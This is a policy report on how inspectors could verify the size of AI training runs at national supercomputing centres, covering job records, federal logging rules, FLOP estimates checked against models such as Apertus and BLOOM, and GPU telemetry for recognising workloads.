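This ranking is good for the job record, which the scheduler creates in the management zone. It is less helpful for working out what a program did, because that evidence would come mainly from the computing zone. There are practical reasons for the ranking, since thousands of nodes running the same program may all log the same event, and the volume can slow the machine down. The draft therefore encourages centres to remove duplicate entries and to consider logging fewer types of event where the risk is tolerable. It also suggests keeping logs for different lengths of time, depending on how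 useful they are for audits.

A gap in the logs may have an innocent cause. Some nodes have no disks of their own and send their log entries to a central service. If that service fails, entries can be lost because the nodes have no lasting place to store them. An inspector who finds a missing hour should check for a record of an outage before suspecting anyone.

Administrators are best placed to change a log. Ordinary users reach the scheduler only through its commands, and the 2024 guide says that only administrators with special authorisation may log in to the management zone. Depending on how a centre has configured its compute nodes, though, full control of one can amount to full control of them all. The guide also lists insiders, who may already have the access they need, among the threats that every centre faces. So few people at a well-run centre could alter a job record, but a verifier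 would have to ask how many.

The draft overlay includes several measures that make administrators' actions easier to trace. Administrators should enter the management zone by a defined route, separate from the one users take. Those with full control of the system should run ordinary research jobs from separate user accounts, not their privileged ones. The draft also advises caution in cutting back the log of privileged actions, since losing those entries may be riskier than losing others. An inspector could use this log to see whether an administrator had been working on the accounting system around the time of a disputed job.

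All of this helps most when different people look after different records. Guo and colleagues describe how a centre collects logs from across the supercomputer and forwards the relevant ones to a security monitoring system, which may sit outside the supercomputer. If a separate team runs that system, the verifier can compare the two copies and spot a change made to only one. However, centres forward logs for security reasons, so the job records may not be among them.

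The draft keeps the general federal controls for protecting logs and adds no advice specific to supercomputers. NIST released the final overlay on 4 May 2026, according to its *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group*. Like the draft, the final version adapts 60 controls, according to its abstract (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026). Guo and colleagues call it guidance that centres can adopt and customise, and the 2024 guide is, in its own words, "a conceptual guide, not a checklist". A verifier therefore cannot assume that a centre follows every recommendation and would have to check that centre's security plan.

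### The 2026 logging rules

For detailed advice on logging, the draft overlay referred centres to a 2021 White House memorandum. The Office of Management and Budget rescinded that memorandum on 22 May 2026 in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026). Vought's main complaint was that the 2021 memorandum required agencies to keep vast quantities of logs with no clear use, which most agencies found neither feasible nor affordable.

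The new rules cover systems that federal agencies own or that others operate for them. This presumably includes Oak Ridge's machines, which a contractor runs for the Department of Energy. The rules exclude national security systems, so they would not help a verifier check a classified supercomputer.

Agencies must be able to search their logs for at least six months and retrieve them for at least a year. The logs must have accurate timestamps and show who performed an operation, who gained new privileges and which items were accessed, modified or destroyed. Vought is concerned with cyberattacks and does not mention schedulers or job records, but such logs could help show whether anyone had tampered with a job record.

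A year is short for this purpose. Suppose a training run ended in June 2025 and an inspector asked about it in December 2026. The job record might well survive, since some centres keep theirs for many years. But the centre could have deleted the security logs from the time of the run, unless another records rule required it to keep them. The inspector would then be unable to check from the logs whether anyone had changed the job record soon after the run.

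Vought also sets out levels of maturity for managing logs. At level 1, an agency only has to store them. At level 2, it must also encrypt the stored logs. At level 3, it must also encrypt logs while they travel between systems and regularly hash them. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different string. If a log's hash is the same as it was last year, nobody has changed the log since. At level 4, the agency must also control access more tightly and get two approvals before anyone retires a log.

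Hashing is the most useful of these measures for a verifier, but it reveals only changes made after the first hash, so an entry that was wrong from the start will pass. Comparing hashes also proves much less if the administrators who control the log control the hashes too than if an outside body received a copy when the hashes were made.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 90 days to publish a technical design for logging, and agencies must reach level 3 within 320 days after the design is published. If CISA published on the last permitted day, the level 3 deadline falls in early July 2027. Level 4 has no deadline.

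The levels also set targets for equipment inventories, and level 3 requires an inventory to include at least 90 per cent of a system's assets. This may be reasonable for cybersecurity, where covering most of the equipment removes most of the risk, but a verifier who wants to rule out an undeclared training run needs a stricter standard. A tenth of Frontier's compute nodes is nearly 1,000 servers. A centre surely knows how many nodes it has, but meeting the federal target would not prove that it had listed them all.

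Outsiders get access to the logs only when an agency knows or suspects that someone has broken into its network. The agency must then give CISA and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) the logs they request. This shows that a centre can hand over such records under an agreed procedure. But both bodies belong to the same government as the agency, and a suspicion that a project had trained the wrong model would not trigger the duty unless there was also a suspected break-in.

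### Misuse and what it says about detection

In May 2020, several European supercomputing centres suspended user access after discovering intrusions. Institutions have also caught people with legitimate access mining cryptocurrency. The mining cases test different safeguards from the intrusions, because the miners had already passed the centre's vetting and were deliberately breaking its rules. That makes them closer to a project that trains an undeclared model.

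In 2024, Oak Ridge's security team tracked 21 security events that went beyond routine automated probing from the internet. Abraham and colleagues report that none led to malicious attackers compromising the centre's systems. The team treated each event as a live incident and used it to practise its response.

The 21 events may not all have been attempts at misuse, because the category includes the public announcement of a serious software flaw, which involves no wrongdoing at Oak Ridge. It also includes suspicious behaviour by users and unexpected patterns in the logs, but Abraham and colleagues do not say how many events were of each type or whether any user had broken the rules. A year with no compromises could still have included some misuse, since an authorised user can run a prohibited job without an attacker compromising the system.

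Nobody can calculate the detection rate for misuse, because undetected cases leave no report. The number of detected cases is also uncertain. *NIST HPC Security Working Group* (Guo, 2024) points out that institutions that run supercomputers often work in isolation from each other and consider some security information too sensitive to publish. Some of the misuse that centres discover has therefore probably never become public.

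The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. NIST's 2024 guide says that applications that do not fit a machine's mission can consume extreme amounts of computing, slow the system down or halt it. Staff and other users would soon notice these effects. An undeclared training run by an approved AI project might cause no such trouble, because it would use nodes the scheduler had assigned to the project for a type of work the centre expected. If a centre catches disruptive misuse, that is therefore weak evidence that it would catch such a run.

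A centre could measure its detection rate by having trusted staff run a known number of harmless jobs that do not match their projects' descriptions, then counting how many the security team notices. The result would apply only to that centre and to jobs like those in the test, but the rate would at least be calculated from a known total.

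## Estimating the size of a run, tested on published models

A well-kept job record shows how many GPUs a project held and for how long, but the size of a training run is measured in operations. There are two common ways to estimate this. The hardware estimate starts from the centre's GPU-hours, and the model estimate starts from the developer's description of the model. At a national centre, the GPU-hours and the description come from separate bodies, so a verifier can check one estimate against the other. A few developers have published enough about their runs on public machines to try this check.

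### The two formulas

The hardware estimate is the formula for compute given earlier, rewritten in the units of a centre's accounts:

compute (FLOP) = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

The 3,600 converts hours to seconds. Utilisation is the main unknown. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20 to 60 per cent for language models. It is below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data to move through memory and for other calculations to finish. So even with perfect job records, the highest plausible estimate is three times the lowest.

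The model estimate does not involve the hardware at all:

compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. In the forward pass, the model predicts each next token in a text. This takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the training program works out how to adjust each parameter to improve the prediction. This takes about twice as many operations, or four, for a total of about six per parameter per token.

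The formula assumes a dense model, in which every parameter is active for every token. For models that activate only some of their parameters at a time, Erben and colleagues count only the active ones. The formula also leaves out part of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to others in the same text. The omitted part grows with the length of the text but is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP and a more detailed count gives 4.06×10^25.

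A verifier can count the parameters directly if the developer hands over the model. The number of tokens is harder to confirm, because the model contains no record of how much text it was trained on.

### The European Commission's rules

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow developers to use either formula, or any other method, as long as they believe the true figure is within 30 per cent of the one they report. A developer who reports 8×10^24 FLOP is therefore saying that the true figure is probably between 5.6×10^24 and 10.4×10^24, a range that includes the threshold of 10^25. Developers must also document their assumptions.

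The guidelines are dated 18 July 2025 and are not binding. The European Commission has said it will review them when necessary and may amend or withdraw them, so a verifier should confirm which version is in force.

To decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, developers add up the compute that contributed to its capabilities. This covers only part of what a project does on a supercomputer:

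| Work | Must the developer count it? |
|---|---|
| Training that changes the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples later discarded | Yes |
| Testing the finished model | No |
| Experiments that only taught the researchers something | No |
| Training a larger model whose outputs this one learns from | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

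A centre charges for all six, so the project's total GPU-hours will overstate the regulated quantity unless the developer did some of the countable work elsewhere.

The Commission illustrates the hardware estimate with a language model of 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. It uses a peak rate of 9.89×10^14 FLOP/s and arrives at 6.5×10^23 FLOP. At full speed, the chips would perform 370,000 × 3,600 × 9.89×10^14 = 1.32×10^24 FLOP in those hours, so the Commission's estimate implies a utilisation of about 50 per cent. That percentage is an assumption carried over from another example rather than a measurement.

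The assumed utilisation may be too high for this model. By the formula based on parameters and tokens, a dense model with 1 billion parameters would need about 108 trillion training tokens to reach 6.5×10^23 FLOP. None of the Commission's other examples used more than 36 trillion. If this model also used 36 trillion, the formula would give 2.2×10^23 FLOP, a third of the published figure, and utilisation would be only 16 per cent. Perhaps the chips ran slowly, or the 370,000 hours included other work. The Commission applies only one method to each of its eight examples, so the guidelines do not show the discrepancy.

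### Apertus on Alps

Apertus is a pair of open language models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) trained them on the centre's Alps machine and released them in September 2025. Apertus is the best public test of the two formulas at a national centre because its developers have published the models, the code, the number of tokens and an estimate of the GPU-hours.

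*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger model trained on 15 trillion tokens. The simple formula gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3×10^24 FLOP. The paper's more detailed count is 6.74×10^24, or 7 per cent higher. Nearly all of the difference is the cost of attention, which the formula omits.

They put the main run at about 6 million GPU-hours. Alps uses Nvidia's GH200, which combines a conventional processor with a GPU of the same generation as the H100, so the Commission's peak rate is reasonable here. At that rate, 6 million GPU-hours would yield 2.14×10^25 FLOP. Dividing the detailed count by this gives a utilisation of 32 per cent.

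A separate measurement supports this figure. In a scaling test of the model on 4,096 GPUs, each GPU processed 723 tokens per second. At about 4.5×10^11 operations per token, this is 33 per cent of the GPU's peak rate.

A verifier who had only the GPU-hours and assumed the Commission's figure of 50 per cent utilisation would estimate 1.07×10^25 FLOP, just above the European threshold. The model's actual training compute was about a third below the threshold, so the verifier would reach the wrong conclusion even with perfect job records.

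On H100-class chips with 16-bit numbers, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 4.7 million GPU-hours at 60 per cent utilisation and 14 million at 20 per cent. A verifier could be fairly confident that a run with fewer GPU-hours than this range used less than 10^25 FLOP, and that one with more exceeded it. Apertus falls inside the range, so whether it exceeded 10^25 FLOP depends on its utilisation.

### Why the chips ran at a third of their peak

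*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes what slowed the run down. In early runs, the number of tokens processed per second varied widely even with the same model and settings. Other users' jobs were competing for the same file system, and a faulty feature in the GPU driver was interrupting the processors. The engineers moved the training data to faster storage and switched off the feature, and the speed became much steadier.

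Once the run was stable, communication between the GPUs became the main bottleneck, because thousands of chips had to exchange results constantly and each exchange added a short delay. At 4,096 GPUs, efficiency was about 80 per cent of perfect scaling from a small job. The chips usually reached their power limit before they overheated, so the engineers shifted some power from memory to computing.

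None of this would change the number of GPU-hours in the accounts. A verifier would need the training program's log of its progress to tell slow training from fast. At least one centre, CSCS, already has some practice in combining these logs with hardware readings, which its engineers did to find faults. The developers have made the training logs public.

The number of GPUs also changed during the run, from 2,048 to 4,096. The European Commission tells developers to apply the hardware formula separately to each period with a constant number of chips and add up the results. Job records suit this method because each record lists the job's nodes and times.

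A verifier would first have to find all the jobs that belonged to the run. The time limit for large jobs was 48 hours, so 90 days of training would take at least 45 jobs. The team used a Slurm setting that stops two jobs with the same user and name from running at once. The run's jobs therefore shared a name, which would make them easier to find.

Research papers often name the allocation they used, so an inspector could ask the centre for the jobs behind a named model. Hernández-Cano and colleagues acknowledge project a06 on Alps. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) gives the grant number for training the French model on Jean Zay, a French national supercomputer, and thanks the centre's staff for operational data.

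### What else is in the GPU-hours

Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that the figure of 6 million GPU-hours for Apertus is an underestimate, because it leaves out the time spent loading the model, early performance problems, failures and downtime. They estimate that, with a working set-up, training the model would realistically take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, overheads included. That is 8.8 million GPU-hours, 47 per cent more, and lowers the implied utilisation to 21 per cent.

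If the run had gone this way, the scheduler's total would probably be closer to the higher figure, because it includes the time a job spends loading the model or recovering from a fault, though not the time between jobs. A verifier who compares a developer's GPU-hours with the centre's should therefore expect the centre's number to be larger and ask what the developer left out.

Failures also force a run to repeat work. The program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which it can restart, and a failure loses any work done since the last one. The Apertus team saved a checkpoint every 250 steps. At full scale, a step took a little under six seconds, so each failure lost at most about 24 minutes of training, plus the time to restart, and failures came every few hours. For Llama 3, which failed about every three hours, Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures reduced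 utilisation by only about 1 per cent. With frequent checkpoints, failures are a fairly small source of error, and slow running is a larger one.

Experiments can affect the estimate much more than failures do. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, was trained on Jean Zay in 2022. *BLOOM* (2022) attributes about 37 per cent of the project's computing emissions to the final training run and the rest to earlier runs, evaluation and other work. If GPU-hours were divided in the same way, the project's total would be 2.7 times the hours of the final run. A verifier who treated the whole allocation as a single run would make a larger error than one who guessed the utilisation badly.

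BLOOM also shows how energy use can substitute for missing GPU-hours. The final training used 433 megawatt-hours. At 400 watts per GPU, the rated power of the Nvidia A100 chips of that period, this is about 1.1 million GPU-hours. The Commission takes the peak rate of an A100 as 3×10^14 FLOP/s, so even at full utilisation the run could not have exceeded about 1.2×10^24 FLOP, an eighth of today's European threshold.

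The published energy figure for Apertus, about 5 gigawatt-hours, is less useful as a check. Hernández-Cano and colleagues calculated it by assuming that each GH200 drew 560 watts over the 90 days, so it depends on the same estimate of time that a verifier would want to test. A meter reading would be independent of that estimate.

### Number formats and repeated calculations

The peak rate in the formula has to match the number format that the program used. Coles and colleagues give the performance of Alps's GH200 chips as about 434×10^15 FLOP/s in double precision, or 4×10^13 for each of the 10,752 GPUs. Anyone who put that figure into the formula would get a utilisation of more than 700 per cent for Apertus, which is impossible, so this error at least would be easy to notice.

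A switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers is harder to spot. It doubles the GPU's peak rate, but training may speed up by much less. The developers of the smaller Apertus model switched most of its main calculations to 8-bit numbers partway through training, and its speed rose by 26 per cent, from 6,960 to 8,790 tokens per second per GPU. Utilisation fell from about 34 per cent of the 16-bit peak to about 21 per cent of the 8-bit peak.

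After another 300 billion tokens, the model's errors increased sharply, so the developers went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued with 16-bit numbers. The abandoned training would have taken about 9,500 GPU-hours at that speed. The centre's accounts would include those hours even though they didn't contribute to the finished model.

The European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, so it matters whether a run used 8-bit numbers. If a verifier does not know the number format, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak rate for the smallest format in use. This may overestimate the run's size, which they consider the safer mistake.

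Repeated calculations cause a different problem. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them takes a lot of memory, so many training programs discard some and recalculate them when needed. In the extreme case, the program repeats the whole forward pass and performs eight operations per parameter per token instead of six.

A device that counted every operation on the chip would then give a total a third higher than the model estimate. Both numbers would be correct, but the Commission does not require developers to count the repeated operations. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) also leaves them out, so it is the right measure of utilisation for the hardware formula here. The figures of 32 and 21 per cent for the larger Apertus model are MFU figures, because they are based on the operations that the model needed.

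### How much disagreement is normal

Both formulas are approximate, so their results are likely to differ somewhat. Erben and colleagues report that honest estimates typically agree to within a factor of two, even when some of the inputs are guesses. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that a developer had broken the rules.

The last column of this table shows how far apart the estimates would be if a verifier assumed 50 per cent utilisation in every case.

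| Run | GPU-hours | Tokens | Model estimate (FLOP) | Implied utilisation | Hardware estimate ÷ model estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B, main run | 6.0 million | 15 trillion | 6.7×10^24 | 32% | 1.6 |
| Apertus 70B, 90 days with overheads | 8.8 million | 15 trillion | 6.7×10^24 | 21% | 2.3 |
| Apertus 8B | 0.6 million | 15 trillion | 7.2×10^23 | 34% | 1.5 |
| Commission's 1-billion-parameter example | 0.37 million | 36 trillion (assumed) | 2.2×10^23 | 16% | 3.0 |

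The GPU-hours for Apertus 8B are calculated from its reported speed, so that row is not an independent test. The last row depends on a guess at the number of tokens. An open, well-documented project can exceed the factor of two if its GPU-hours include overheads and the estimate assumes too high a utilisation. A threefold gap therefore justifies asking questions but is weak evidence of dishonesty.

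A tenfold limit, however, is very generous for a verifier with good records. Most of the disagreement in the table comes from the assumed utilisation and uncertainty about what the hours include. If the centre supplied the hours for each job and the developer supplied a log of tokens processed, the two estimates ought to agree much more closely. Even an unexplained gap of 50 per cent would then be worth investigating.

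Erben and colleagues also warn that comparing estimates cannot reliably detect fraud if the developer supplies all the inputs, because the developer could make false figures agree. This is less of a problem at a national centre with an honest operator, because the operator supplies the GPU-hours.

On balance, Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware estimate for regulators because it is simple, works for any training method and reveals less about the model than the number of parameters and tokens would. They also suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster rather than a log for every GPU. Some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, so individual logs would quickly become unmanageable.

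### How much training the centres could host

National centres have a small and shrinking share of the world's AI computing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) draws on data from about 500 large systems. Companies' share of the total performance rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, while the public sector's fell below 20 per cent. The leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year and the leading public ones 1.9-fold. The dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of all AI supercomputer capacity, so these shares are approximate.

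In 2019, the leading machine was Summit, a public supercomputer at Oak Ridge. By March 2025 it was Colossus, owned by the AI company xAI, which had 200,000 AI chips and more than 50 times Summit's performance. At the utilisation Apertus achieved, Colossus could have completed a run of 10^25 FLOP in under two days. All of Alps's GH200 chips together would need about 34 days.

Thirty-four days is still short enough for a national centre to host such a run, if it gave the project most of the machine. A verifier can work out the largest training run a centre could have done in a year by treating all its GPU-hours as one run. For example, the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility reports that in 2024 its Polaris machine delivered 2,555,700 node-hours to INCITE projects, 601,600 to ALCC projects and 966,200 to discretionary ones, or 4.12 million in total.

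Each Polaris node has four A100s, so this is 16.5 million GPU-hours. At the Commission's peak rate for an A100, the upper bound is 16.5 million × 3,600 × 3×10^14 = 1.8×10^25 FLOP. A single run could have reached the European threshold only if it had used all of those hours at above 56 per cent utilisation. At 32 per cent, the whole year's work comes to 5.7×10^24 FLOP, less than Apertus alone.

Argonne also reports that Polaris had a "utilization" of 94.7 per cent that year. This is the share of available node time that jobs occupied, and it doesn't measure how fast the chips were calculating. Using it in the hardware formula would overestimate the compute about threefold.

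The same calculation for two larger machines gives very different results:

| Machine and period | GPU-hours | Upper bound at peak rate (FLOP) | At 32% utilisation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris, three main programmes, 2024 | 16.5 million | 1.8×10^25 | 5.7×10^24 |
| Alps, all GH200 chips, a full year | 94 million | 3.4×10^26 | 1.1×10^26 |
| Frontier, all jobs, 2024 | 580 million | 5.3×10^26 | 1.7×10^26 |

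The rows for Alps and Frontier are both generous estimates. The Alps row assumes that the chips never stop. The Frontier row uses the node-hours in Oak Ridge's annual assessment and the earlier assumption that AI training could run at ten times the double-precision peak.

In a year, Alps or Frontier could in principle host ten or more runs at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or roughly one at the former US threshold of 10^26. The annual total therefore cannot rule out a large run on machines of this size, though it very nearly can on Polaris. But a run of 10^25 FLOP on Alps at 32 per cent utilisation would take about 8.8 million GPU-hours, more than 9 per cent of the year's supply. Only a few projects could have used that much, and a verifier could examine each of them. Neither machine could have completed a training run the size of Grok 4's, about 5×10^26 FLOP, in a year of realistic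 use.

Access programmes that spread time over many projects offer much less. The pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource gives US researchers time on existing public machines. In 2024, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the pilot had allocated AI projects about 3.2×10^24 FLOP in total, assuming full utilisation. At 32 per cent utilisation, the total would be about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, shared among many projects. Summit supplied 87.5 per cent of the pilot's capacity and was due to shut down that October, so the estimate is now mainly of historical interest.

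CSET equated the pilot's capacity of 3.77×10^18 FLOP/s with about 5,000 H100s. At the Commission's peak rate, the same capacity would equal about 3,800. CSET probably assumed a slower version of the H100, since Nvidia sells more than one. A verifier who knows only that a centre has "H100s" could misjudge its capacity by about 30 per cent, even before considering utilisation.

Newer public machines have raised the limit again. Argonne opened Aurora to users in 2025, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *2025 Annual Report*, and ExecutiveGov, a news site, reports that it has 63,744 GPUs. These could supply up to 558 million GPU-hours in a year, 93 times the figure for the main Apertus run, although Aurora's Intel chips have a different peak rate. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (2026) now publishes a data file for Aurora, apparently of job records, covering 1 January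 to 16 July 2026. Outsiders could use such a file to replace the theoretical maximum with the hours that jobs took.

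## What telemetry from working supercomputers reveals about jobs

The hardware estimate depends on how fast the chips worked, which no job record contains. Many centres measure something close to it through telemetry, the regular readings of power draw, temperature, memory use and so on that monitoring systems take while jobs run. These readings also differ between kinds of program, so researchers have tried to use them to work out what a job was doing. Most users of a working supercomputer have no reason to hide what they run, so studies of ordinary jobs show the best case for a verifier.

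### What centres measure

Centres collect telemetry to run their machines well. In *Monitoring and characterizing GPU Usage*, for example, Weakley, Michael and colleagues want to know how, and how much, researchers use a system's accelerators, because this matters for operations and planning. Other centres look for faults, wasted capacity or ways to save electricity. Centres vary a good deal in what they measure and how often.

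| Measurement | Example | How often |
|---|---|---|
| GPU activity, memory, temperature and power | MIT Supercloud | 10 times a second |
| Activity of each type of arithmetic unit on the GPU, memory, traffic between chips | Perlmutter | Every 10 seconds |
| Power of each node and its components | Summit | Every second |
| GPU energy | Frontier | Up to 1,000 times a second |
| Processor use, memory, data read and written | MIT Supercloud | Every 10 seconds |
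| Node load and file-system delays | MIT Supercloud | Every 5 minutes |

*Fine-Grained Application Energy and Power Measurements on the Frontier Exascale System* (Hernandez and Elwasif, 2025) compares two sets of power readings from Frontier. The GPU's own software provides a new reading every millisecond, and separate counters in each node provide one every 100 milliseconds. The node counters reacted late to sudden changes in power and smoothed them out. This delay and smoothing hardly matter for a training run that lasts weeks, but they could hide short patterns that help to identify a program.

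A verifier should give little weight to readings that users collect themselves, because users decide whether to collect them and can edit them afterwards. On Frontier, for example, AMD provides a monitoring tool called Omnistat. Users switch it on by adding commands to their job scripts, and by default it stores the results in the project's own directory. Oak Ridge also has power readings that do not depend on the user. They are "out-of-band", meaning that separate hardware takes them without involving the processors that run the job.

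*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that collecting basic telemetry from the counters built into Nvidia GPUs does not measurably slow a job. A profiler, a tool that examines each small piece of a program as it runs on the chip, can add 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to the running time. A one-hour job would then take between 13 and 54 hours, so no centre could run a profiler continuously. Telemetry also has to be stored, and Summit's power readings for 2021 came to 268 billion rows.

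A raw reading usually includes a time and the name of a node, but no job number. To match the reading to a job, the centre looks up what the scheduler had placed on that node at that time. This works well on Perlmutter, where a job always gets all four GPUs in a node. On the MIT Supercloud, the two GPUs in a node can belong to different users, so the centre must track each GPU separately.

Network and file-system data are harder to use. Perlmutter's counters cover traffic between the GPUs in a node and between each GPU and the rest of the node. *Longitudinal Data Analytics of HPC Systems and Applications* (Cankur, 2026) combines network telemetry with scheduler data to find similar runs without any knowledge of the code. This method could help a verifier link the many jobs that make up one training run. File-system logs record events such as opening, renaming and deleting files, which might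 show a program saving checkpoints. But the team behind the Supercloud data said that an easy way to link those logs to jobs still had to be found.

### The MIT Supercloud dataset

The best-known public collection of telemetry comes from TX-Gaia, a cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with 448 Nvidia V100 GPUs in 224 nodes and 480 nodes without GPUs. *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (Samsi, Weiss and colleagues, 2021) describes the data and how it was gathered. The scheduler starts a collector when each job begins and stops it when the job ends. The collector writes to the node's own disk and copies the data to central storage afterwards, to avoid slowing other jobs. By 2021 the dataset included processor readings from more than a million jobs, nearly 90,000 series of GPU readings, and data from the building, including the speed of the exhaust fans.

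Before publication, the team removed job names and working directories and anonymised the users, jobs and nodes. Each job keeps the same code in every file, so outsiders can still connect its readings to its scheduler record.

Only a small part of the data is labelled with the program that was running. The researchers produced this part by running well-known neural networks and labelling each job by hand. The much larger unlabelled part covered more than 500,000 jobs in 2021. Samsi and colleagues listed as an open question whether such data could be used to distinguish AI jobs from other computing, or to spot users mining cryptocurrency.

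About 85 per cent of the GPU jobs used a single GPU, and the median job ran for around four minutes. Among jobs spread over several nodes, half left their GPUs almost idle, perhaps because people were testing or debugging, and the other half kept them more than 80 per cent busy. Yet *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026), which uses readings from March to September 2021, found that jobs longer than a day accounted for 70 per cent of the GPU-hours. A verifier interested in large runs could therefore ignore most of the jobs and still cover most of the computing.

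The same paper also reports how complete the readings were. The researchers converted the GPU timestamps from US Eastern time to match the scheduler's, then compared the number of GPUs that had telemetry with the number the scheduler had assigned. The median ratio was 1.00, but in a tenth of all minutes it was below about 0.86, meaning that more than about one in seven assigned GPUs had no readings. Nobody suggests that anything improper happened, so a verifier would have to expect gaps of this size even at an honest centre.

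GPUs that the scheduler had not assigned to any job have no readings, so *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting* assumed that each drew 40 watts. A program that bypassed the scheduler would be missing from the GPU data, but it might still appear in the five-minute node readings, which the centre collects whether or not a job is running.

### A month of GPU jobs at NERSC

The Supercloud cluster is small and its GPUs are old. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) gives a better picture of a national centre. It uses data from 1 March to 1 April 2025 on Perlmutter, which has 7,168 Nvidia A100 GPUs in 1,792 nodes. The analysis covers 75,703 jobs and excludes staff jobs, jobs shorter than three minutes and jobs that barely used their GPUs.

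About 85 per cent of these jobs ran on a single node. No job ran longer than 48 hours, the centre's limit. Of the single-node jobs, 12 per cent never used three of their four GPUs, so the accounts recorded at least four times as many GPU-hours as those jobs used.

Nvidia's GPU utilisation counter measures the share of time in which at least some part of a program was running on the GPU, even if most of the chip was idle. This differs from the utilisation in the hardware formula. Jobs with 33 to 512 GPUs had the highest average utilisation on this counter, at 47 to 48 per cent. The median for jobs above 512 GPUs was only about 20 per cent.

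Other counters come closer to what the formula needs. They give the share of time that each type of arithmetic unit was active, including the tensor cores, which are circuits for multiplying blocks of numbers and do most of the work in AI training. Cankur and colleagues multiplied these shares by the manufacturer's peak rates to estimate how fast a job was calculating. They wanted to know whether the arithmetic or the memory was holding each job back, and found that memory was the limit for 81 per cent of jobs. A verifier could use the same method to estimate compute:

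compute (FLOP) ≈ number of GPUs × seconds × tensor-core activity × peak FLOP/s

Suppose a job held 512 A100s for 48 hours and its tensor cores were active 30 per cent of the time. At the peak rate of 3×10^14 FLOP/s used earlier, this comes to about 8×10^21 FLOP. This estimate is better than one from the scheduler log alone because it uses measured utilisation rather than a guess, but it is still rough. An active unit may not be working at full speed, and the total includes any calculations the program repeated to save memory. The number format matters even more, because an A100's tensor cores are 16 times faster with 16-bit numbers than in double precision, and the general tensor-core counter does not record which format they used.

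Double precision was the usual format on Perlmutter. In 44 per cent of jobs, the double-precision units were the only arithmetic units with significant activity, which points to simulation rather than AI training. Tensor cores were active in at least 28 per cent of jobs, but most of those jobs also used the double-precision units. Some simulations also multiply large blocks of numbers, so tensor-core activity justifies a closer look at a job but doesn't prove that it is AI training. Only 6 per cent of jobs used the tensor cores alone. These jobs kept their GPUs busy just 20 per cent of the time on average, so few of them can have resembled an efficient large training run.

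### Recognising programs from their readings

If each program had a distinctive pattern of power use, a centre could check what a job was running without looking at its code. Early experiments tested this on programs that did not use GPUs.

Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, aimed to detect misuse. They cite a 2014 case in which researchers mined cryptocurrency on a machine belonging to the US National Science Foundation. Their experiments, from 2015 to 2017, used one electrical sensor for a rack of 36 nodes at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They ran 12 benchmark programs, which imitate typical scientific calculations, 50 times each. They then trained a machine-learning program to recognise each benchmark from short stretches of the current, recorded 120 times a second.

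Two programs finished too quickly to classify. Of the other ten, the classifier recognised three perfectly but found only 3 per cent of the samples from another, and it confused several whose power draw was nearly constant. Copos and Peisert added recordings of other programs together to imitate a busy rack. Accuracy fell on average, but they could still pick out one power-intensive program while ten others were running. This is mildly encouraging for a verifier, since a large training run also draws a lot of power. They did not test the classifier against users who tried to avoid recognition.

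*Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures* (Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues, 2021) tested the same idea on a single IBM server with six benchmarks. It used four runs of each benchmark to train the classifier and two to test it. The F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100 per cent, was 98 per cent when each benchmark always ran in the same way. It fell to 85 per cent for a second set of versions that ran with varying numbers of parallel threads. Changing how a familiar program runs can therefore make it harder to recognise, even when the user is honest.

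*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether one minute of GPU readings could identify which of 26 neural network designs a job used. The test covered 3,430 labelled jobs from the Supercloud data. The best method was right 93 per cent of the time with a minute from the middle of the job. The best result with the first minute was 83 per cent, possibly because many programs begin by loading and preparing data in much the same way.

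The 93 per cent figure may be too high. A job on several GPUs produced several series of readings, and the 3,430 jobs produced more than 17,000 series. Tang and colleagues used 80 per cent of the data for training and 20 per cent for testing, but they do not say whether they kept all the series from one job in the same set. If they did not, the classifier may have been trained on near-copies of its test cases.

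Every class in that test was a neural network, so the result does not show that telemetry can separate AI from simulation. Rahman and Tajdari nevertheless cite it as evidence of this, along with 2025 work by Weakley and others. Rahman and Tajdari's own tests are better evidence because they included simulation, rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

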